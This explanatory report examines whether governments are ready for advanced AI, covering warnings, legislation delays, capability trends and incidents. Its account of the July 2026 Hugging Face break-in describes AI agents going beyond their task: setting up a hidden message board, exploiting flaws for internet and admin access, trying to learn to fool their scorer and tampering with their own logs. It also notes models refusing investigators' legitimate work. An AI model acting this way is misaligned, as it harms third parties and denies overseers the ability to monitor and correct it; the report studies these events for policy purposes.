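# Policy responses to claims that society is unprepared for advanced AI

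## Who says society is unprepared for advanced AI, and what they mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. One such model, Anthropic's Claude, can draft contracts, write software and answer questions in biology. Since 2023, and far more often during 2026, people who build or study these models have warned that governments and other institutions are not ready for them. They call for measures ranging from reporting requirements to an outright ban. Critics reply that the danger is overstated, or that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them.

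Much of the argument depends on what "prepared" means. In policy, preparedness is the ability of institutions to foresee a danger, act on it lawfully and in time, and limit the damage if it arrives. An institution can have one of these abilities and lack the others.

### The terms behind the warnings

Researchers often measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

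Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems. An engineer might ask a model to write five variants of a training program, test them overnight and report which learned fastest. Some of this is already routine. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* describes models that write software and analyse experiments to help develop newer models, while people stay in charge.

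Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Model A designs and trains model B, B does the same for C, and each round may go faster because the model doing the research is more capable. People use the term loosely. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", so he presumably thinks the full cycle has not begun.

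Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. An example would be an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) that copies itself to servers its developer does not own and keeps running after the developer shuts down the original. "Going rogue" is a milder idea. An agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond the task that people gave it, as Veiga (2026) explains in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models on a set of hacking problems, and they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei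 concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable group of agents with the same disposition.

### Four claims inside one word

"Unprepared" can stand for any of four claims, and each has its own remedies.

| Claim | What it would look like | Measures that answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot see what companies are building | A company hands half of its research to AI systems, and no official learns of it for months | Reporting duties; embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee |
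| Governments lack the legal power to act | Officials see an alarming test result and can only ask the company to hold the model back | Mandatory testing with the power to block a release; waiting periods, pauses and bans |
| Governments could not respond to an emergency | AI agents attack a power grid, and nobody has settled which agency leads or who may order a shutdown | Emergency plans and powers; defences against cyber and biological attack |
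| Society could not absorb the effects | Employers shed office staff faster than retraining or unemployment insurance can cope | Support for workers; new public revenue |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A government with an excellent testing institute might identify every danger and still have no legal power to stop a release. Another government might be able to ban some kind of model, but the ban would do little if no inspector could tell whether a company was training one. Evidence for one claim is also a poor guide to others. The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to oversight and emergencies, but it provides almost no evidence about whether labour markets can adjust.

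The proposal known as pacing doesn't fit in any single row. It means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Pacing repairs none of the four gaps by itself, but it could allow more time to repair them. It is relevant to all four claims because each depends on how fast AI advances. For example, a legislature that needs three years to pass a law is much better prepared for a technology that matures in ten years than for one that matures in two.

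### The main warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more capable than GPT-4, then the leading system. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, according to Veiga, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, and he asks what people would have done with the extra time.

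By June 2026, Amodei's complaint was that institutions moved too slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition, and that policymakers' first steps were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He called for binding rules on testing. He also acknowledged that Anthropic itself had until then asked for little more than transparency, partly because nobody could say what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed them. This admission weakens the claim that governments were simply inattentive.

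The employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed on 28 July. The signatories note that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They say the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They therefore think industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time". But they argue that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. So they ask the US government to back an international effort to create the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They leave open whether and when to use those tools.

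One copy of the letter carries 1,171 names. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* put the number at more than 1,100 on the day of publication, and The Decoder at more than 1,200. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort. "Employee letter" undersells the seniority of some who signed:

- from Anthropic, Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah
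- from OpenAI, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen
- from Meta, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division
- from Google, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment
- from Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, its chief scientist, John Schulman

The signatories' personal comments show that they disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wants it slowed. Danny Sawyer of Google, cited by The Decoder, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good; he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Schulman would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in. Zhao comes closest to calling society unprepared, describing a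 rate of progress "that our society might not be ready for". The number of signatures is good evidence that worry about speed is common inside these companies, but much weaker evidence for any particular measure. In a reply quoted by Reuters, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

On 28 September the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by Alan Chan and colleagues. The paper concerns an explosion in which automated AI research compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to gain visibility into the automation of AI research, develop ways to steer or constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. These priorities touch all four claims, because preparing society covers emergency plans as well as disruption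 to jobs. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues call such an explosion far from certain.

One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, left Google in 2023 and won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work that underlies today's AI. Pergram (2026) reported in *Reporter's Notebook* in September that Hinton had warned Congress had a year at most to act; Common Dreams quotes him as saying "maybe a year". Taken literally, that deadline falls in the autumn of 2027.

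The most recent prominent warning came on 22 November from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, and the next year would matter greatly. He was reacting in part to a claim that the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, had been proved with Claude's help. Common Dreams described the proof as unverified, while Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* cited a report that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path" but did not describe an alternative. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang had neither promised a slowdown at Meta nor asked the government to impose one.

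### Who is speaking

Company leaders and campaigners describe the dangers of AI in similar language but want different things. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might then build it first and people would lose its benefits. Campaigners mostly want it stopped, at least for a time. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people endorsed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 letter on superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds in virtually every field). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that a new group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier development. Campaigners are also more varied than the technical debate suggests. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA,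 the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders all back *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI.

Employees fall somewhere between, and a few have left. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%. Academics such as Hinton and Stuart Russell of Berkeley have no AI product to sell, but academics and company employees are not always separate groups. Dawn Song is both a Berkeley professor and a vice president at Meta, and her name is on both the employee letter and the GovAI paper, which Pachocki and Clark also co-wrote. The warnings of 2026 therefore come from overlapping groups of people and are not fully independent. Veiga found no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is or how soon one might come.

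### The bodies that would have to act

Most frontier companies are American, so most of these appeals go to Washington. Congress can write binding federal rules for AI companies and give agencies the power to enforce them. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress promoted AI and declined to restrict it.

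The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal and external audits. He then created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend a federal response, with an extension possible. Its name comes from an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that scientists already use the term for systems that outdo humans at every conceivable task, which today's models do not do.

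The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government, has a new official name that uses the order's vocabulary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the new name and lists the center's duties. The center works with developers through voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks". The examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and do not include loss of control. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

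US states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency laws for AI developers, and Amodei says Anthropic supported all three. Abroad, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

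Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), counts 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few still open, and expects AI to top the new agenda. It is less clear whether voters wanted AI to be a priority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% named AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question did not separate frontier models from electricity bills, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. An AP-NORC poll in September asked specifically about speed, and 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

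Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. WilmerHale calculates that an override would need at least 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted for it. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Hearings and subpoenas don't need the president's signature, and WilmerHale expects many of them, so Congress may soon learn more about what AI companies are doing without gaining any power to stop it.

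AP found several bills circulating in early December, some of them bipartisan, but no consensus on their main provisions. The leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting. Some lawmakers want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. Lawmakers have yet to agree on whether a federal law should override laws that states have already passed.

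## How ready governments have proved to be

After legislators agree on a law, companies usually have months or years before they must obey it, and AI models keep improving in the meantime. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a delay of *t* months. The two common estimates of *d*, both uncertain, are about four months for recent models and about seven for the longer record since 2019.

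If a bill comes into force 18 months after it passes, the length of the tasks AI models can manage would grow about 6 times in the interim at a seven-month doubling time, and about 23 times at a four-month doubling time. If models could manage two-hour tasks when legislators voted, they would be able to manage tasks of about 12 hours when the law took effect, or about 46 hours on the faster estimate, which is more than a working week.

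### Delay in New York and Brussels

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiations over amendments, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act on 13 March 2024. Its rules for companies that offer general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

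| Interval | Months | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at a seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, passage to effect | 18.6 | 25 times | 6 times |
| RAISE Act, signature to effect | 12.4 | 9 times | 3 times |
| EU AI Act, Parliament's vote to duties for general-purpose models | 16.7 | 18 times | 5 times |
| EU AI Act, Parliament's vote to the power to fine | 28.7 | 140 times | 17 times |

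The last row is the least certain because errors in the doubling time compound. If the doubling time is five months instead of four, 140 falls to about 53.

These multiples don't measure danger, and they can overstate it. If a crime required ten tasks in a row, each at the model's 50% time horizon, with no retries, the model would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The test tasks are also mostly software problems with clear scoring, whereas serious harm tends to require access to a target, a person or system trying to cause it, and sometimes physical materials. Defenders get better models too. But even the sixfold figure would understate the danger if harm stayed near zero through several doublings and then jumped once a model could finish the last difficult step of an attack.

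Some legal provisions also become outdated faster than others. A duty to publish a safety plan applies to whatever model a company builds next. A numerical threshold becomes outdated sooner, which is probably why the EU's legislators let the Commission revise the amount of computing power above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act. Slow lawmaking even helped in one respect, because the Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had time to add them before the bill passed. Delay therefore mostly reduces protection until a law takes effect, and doesn't make the law useless once it does.

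### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

Incidents are a better test of whether anyone notices trouble and how soon the right people hear about it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented incident. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's investigation, as reported by The Next Web in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* and by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

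| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | The first entry appears on an unauthorised message board that OpenAI's agents have set up |
| 26 May | An exploit gives the agents internet access |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but misses the implications |
| 26 June | A second flaw gives the agents administrative access |
| July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests after rebuilding the affected service, and the agents quickly re-establish the board |
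| 10–12 July | The agents find and use Hugging Face credentials |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
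| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI took 68 days to get from the first message to the alert that mattered, which came about eight weeks after one of its teams saw an agent misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. In its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), the company says its security team discovered the activity "internally". Reuters' sources, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), say OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face announced that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

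METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to examine the episode, found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also corrected the early explanation that the agents were looking for test answers. According to Forlini, the agents could already fabricate answers by then and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. As part of that effort, they tampered with the logs of their own actions, which made detection harder and is a problem for any overseer, public or private, who relies on such logs.

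Hugging Face did much better. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and that this system flagged the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. When its investigators then tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, commercial models refused to process the attack code because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Nobody at Hugging Face had planned for this. The company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

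No public body in these accounts detected the agents or worked out whose they were. Law enforcement heard from the victim. OpenAI's admission came five days after the victim's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Congress was still asking for basic facts in August. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) gave OpenAI until 24 August to say when the agent reached the internet and whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had spotted the breach first. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs. Officials may have known more than they have made public, but the episode is still good evidence that governments cannot see what happens inside AI companies. It is weaker evidence that society could not cope, because the victim contained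 the attack and the damage was small. A hospital or a water utility might have fared worse, as few of them have Hugging Face's skills.

A second incident involved a government directly. In a 2 December statement reproduced by NDTV Profit, Senator Bernie Sanders says the Australian prime minister revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's health-care system. Sanders calls it the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government. He does not say when the agent got in, who noticed, or what it reached, so his account cannot be used to estimate how quickly Australian officials reacted. OpenAI had disclosed in late July that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the Hugging Face incident, and "a few" more during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners, who depended on OpenAI reviewing its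 own records to learn of the intrusions.

### The November outages

Sanders also points to the disruptions of November 2026 in air travel, banking and email, and to a multi-day outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. There is no official finding that AI caused them, though a reader could easily conclude that it did because Sanders mentions them just before warning of "catastrophic breakdowns". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that they were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

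The companies attributed the outages to ordinary technical causes. The Korea Times' *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that US outages are linked* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its email failure of 12 November to an earlier network capacity upgrade. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for the banking trouble of 16 November and called it "not cyber-related".

Investigators know most about the air-traffic failure of 13 November. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) telecom network, was replacing copper wire with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's administrator later testified that the technician had not realised the fibre line had a fault. The new router began flooding older routers with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide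 Ground Stop*. Communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 en-route control centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. Officials say in WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble.

Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says that it took hours to find the source of the failure and that an FAA employee helped to pinpoint it. A review by Cisco, which made the older routers, found that L3Harris had prolonged the failure by being slow to detect the instability. Cisco has its own reputation to protect, but slow detection in this network is not new. A similar router upgrade disrupted air traffic in 2009, when an alarm for overloaded routers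 failed.

AI is indirectly linked to the NSA outage. In October, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI helped to find them. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to install the repairs immediately or take vulnerable systems offline. Clayton said that the NSA's classified network failed to restart properly after such a repair on 17 November. Satter, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2026), in *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is ‘fine’*, also describe the flaw as discovered using AI, but The Vanguard USA cites a report that its origin remains unknown. Whichever account is right, the repair brought the network down, and no AI system attacked it.

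Even the basic facts were hard to establish from outside. The NSA cited "scheduled routine maintenance", which fits poorly with an urgent repair. CBS's sources said the network was running again by the Wednesday, but NBC's sources, as relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026), said it was still down on the Thursday.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, drew a lesson that seems more useful than Sanders's. He said in WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* that AI can now find flaws across huge numbers of systems at once, so agencies and companies feel pressure to repair everything immediately, on equipment not built for that pace. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, made a similar point. This doesn't explain every case, since the Irish Times' *Rubio says US not ‘under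 systemic attack’ after series of tech outages* (2026) notes that the FAA had planned its router replacement long before. Other observers wondered about staff cuts, but Satter and colleagues found no evidence that job losses caused any of the failures.

The government also had trouble getting people to believe it. Clayton ruled out a cyberattack on the day the NSA's network failed. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest in history, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account. No evidence so far supports their suspicion, but distrust from both parties could make it harder for the government to get cooperation if something sinister does happen.

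### Rehearsing for worse

The July break-in and the November outages were far less severe than the emergencies that the warnings describe, so the available evidence of how ready governments are for such emergencies comes from rehearsals.

RAND, an American research institute that works largely for the US government, runs a series of exercises called *Infinite Potential*. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that deliberates on crises before the president decides. A facilitator playing the national security adviser presents a scenario, and the players interpret it and recommend a response. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is meant to be both an acute crisis and a signpost on a path to a future transformed by AI. Girven, a member of the team,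 counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. Each run lasted two hours and the total was more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 or 14 players per run.

The numbers behind any single scenario are smaller. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is based on four runs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is based on ten, with 119 participants who included senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In that scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, and a pandemic follows. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the same title (2026), the main result was that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and participants kept returning to resilience, meaning medical countermeasures, threat detection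 and partnerships with industry. The design may have encouraged this result, because people who enter a story after the virus has escaped have little reason to spend their two hours on prevention.

Canada's exercise was broader and had even less to do with measurement. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day. They were security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe how the organisers varied three things: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. From these they built five possible worlds for 2030:

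- progress stalls near the current level
- AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but leaves society vulnerable to misuse and systemic failures
- two or more actors each control a superintelligence
- a single actor controls the only superintelligence
- nobody can control the superintelligence that exists

The main finding was that governments must prepare for all of these, including possible superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota go further, recommending that governments prevent anyone from developing human-level or superhuman AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The workshop doesn't provide enough evidence for this. Its organisers chose scenarios to highlight neglected dangers and asked participants to suppose that they had happened, so participants were almost guaranteed to agree that the dangers deserve preparation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves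 say the report is a starting point and is not authoritative.

An older study, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024), came closer to an audit. It examined whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It identified gaps and recommended ways to fill them. The assessment predates the Super Intelligence Force and every incident described above, so it reflects the government's initial readiness.

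An exercise can show that two agencies both expect to lead, or that nobody knows whom to call at an AI company. It can't show how likely the scenario is, or how officials would behave with real authority, incomplete information and weeks of fatigue. A weakness can also persist after an exercise reveals it. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a simulated influenza pandemic, and a draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge. Within months, much the same confusion arose in the response to COVID-19.

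### Why readiness scores mislead

Rankings of preparedness have a similar record. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. The United States then had a higher COVID-19 death rate than most other rich countries.

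Haider and colleagues (2020) compared countries' preparedness scores with early COVID-19 outcomes and found no correlation with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a larger study published in *The Lancet* in 2022, covered 177 countries and also found that preparedness scores explained little of the difference in outcomes. Trust explained more, as infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more.

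Raw comparisons of deaths make well-prepared countries look worse than they are, because countries with good laboratories and honest statistics record more of their deaths, and richer countries have older populations. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted excess deaths for under-reporting and age, and found that countries with higher scores on the index did suffer less. Several of these researchers had helped to build the index, though the adjustments are reasonable. The evidence probably shows that capacity helps on average, but that a score is little help in predicting whether a particular government will use its capacity well.

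No AI readiness ranking has been tested even that much, because the kind of emergency it would have to predict has not happened. The COVID-19 studies also suggest that the disbelief over November's outages matters more than it might seem, since public trust is hard to measure by counting agencies and laboratories.

### Governments' own use of AI

Officials would need AI tools, among other things, to respond to an AI emergency. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in using AI. If the gap grows, officials may be unable to respond to dangers that AI creates or to oversee organisations with far better tools. Forethought recommends that the government hire more technical staff, simplify procurement and modernise its digital infrastructure.

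But it also warns that hasty, careless adoption could spread unsafe systems through government or give someone a way to subvert its decisions. The risk would be greatest just after a crisis, when agencies that had put off adoption for years tried to complete it in weeks. Forethought suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice. It also considers a worse case, in which the federal government becomes largely ineffective and private or foreign bodies have to take over key functions.

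November's outages give some indirect support to the warning about haste. The NSA was repairing old software, not adopting AI, but according to Clayton, an urgent change to an ageing system took down the network the change was supposed to protect. Hugging Face provides better evidence for starting early. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model, vet it and have it running on their own machines before an incident, because the models it tried first during the attack would not help. A government could follow that advice without buying AI for every office, so a count of AI tools across federal agencies would not show whether it had.

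## Whether AI is advancing as fast and as dangerously as the warnings say

A law that takes 18 months to come into force will lag far behind AI only if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, and that lag is alarming only if the new abilities can do serious harm. The evidence that AI is advancing quickly is better than the evidence that it is dangerous, though critics have good objections to both.

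### What time horizons measure

METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face break-in, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR runs the model on tasks that people have been timed on, then fits a curve of its success rate against the human times to find where it crosses 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Models of that period almost always succeeded on the shortest tasks but couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant, and METR admitted that it was unclear what the rising scores meant for the real world.

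Scores have risen a great deal since. The January 2026 table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4 (released in March 2023) a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) a horizon of 214 minutes, though a later correction lowered recent scores by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. The doubling time depends on the starting date. It is 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019 and 130.8 days from 2023 onwards, while GovAI uses about three months for the period since 2024.

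METR could only say "at least" because its test suite was running out of hard tasks. It had warned in January that the latest models failed few of them, and it later called any reading above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on a new round of METR's tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says the round included far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics,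 and it's unclear how far the gains carry over to work that needs judgment.

William Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who criticised Alexandr Wang's warning, questions how METR's curve measures difficulty. The curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time they take humans, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Models could therefore cross that range quickly without improving much, which probably made growth in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. The best models have been past 30 minutes since early 2025, though, and beyond that point Fithian finds the relationship close to what METR assumed, so his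 correction leaves the recent growth mostly intact.

### Unreliable models and messy work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, objects that a system that succeeds at a task half the time isn't reliable enough to count as able to do it. Time horizons are shorter when the required success rate is higher. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview manages tasks of about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the 14 models tested, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

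Marcus objects to the level of reliability, but the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time has also grown exponentially, from a few seconds in 2020. How much reliability matters depends on the use. A hospital can't use a system that fails half or even a fifth of the time, but a hacker who can easily try again could find one very useful.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, has a stronger case because he compares test scores with real work. OpenAI and Google have both published how often their models complete tasks that their own staff give them. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's models handle tasks of about 16 minutes, even after a generous adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and Google's handle tasks of about 9 minutes. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as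 Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so he sees no sign of compounding progress in that data.

Part of this gap exists because the people being timed differ in how well they know the code. METR's timings come largely from skilled people who had never seen the project before, and when METR compared such outsiders with a project's own maintainers, the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long. The comments on *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* discuss whether to discount horizons for this reason. An OpenAI researcher knows the code well, so a task that takes 16 minutes of that researcher's time might take an outsider from 80 minutes to nearly five hours. That would account for much of a 33-fold gap, but not all of it.

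If the gap stayed constant, it would also mean a shorter delay than its size suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is 20 months of progress at a four-month doubling time and just under three years at seven months. Naam replies that the gap is widening, which a difference in how time is measured can't explain. The gap may be widening because staff hand over harder and vaguer work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and four months of data is too little to settle it.

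### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic says that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March, and GovAI repeats this figure. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, so the raters may share blind spots with the models that did it. The percentage also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74).

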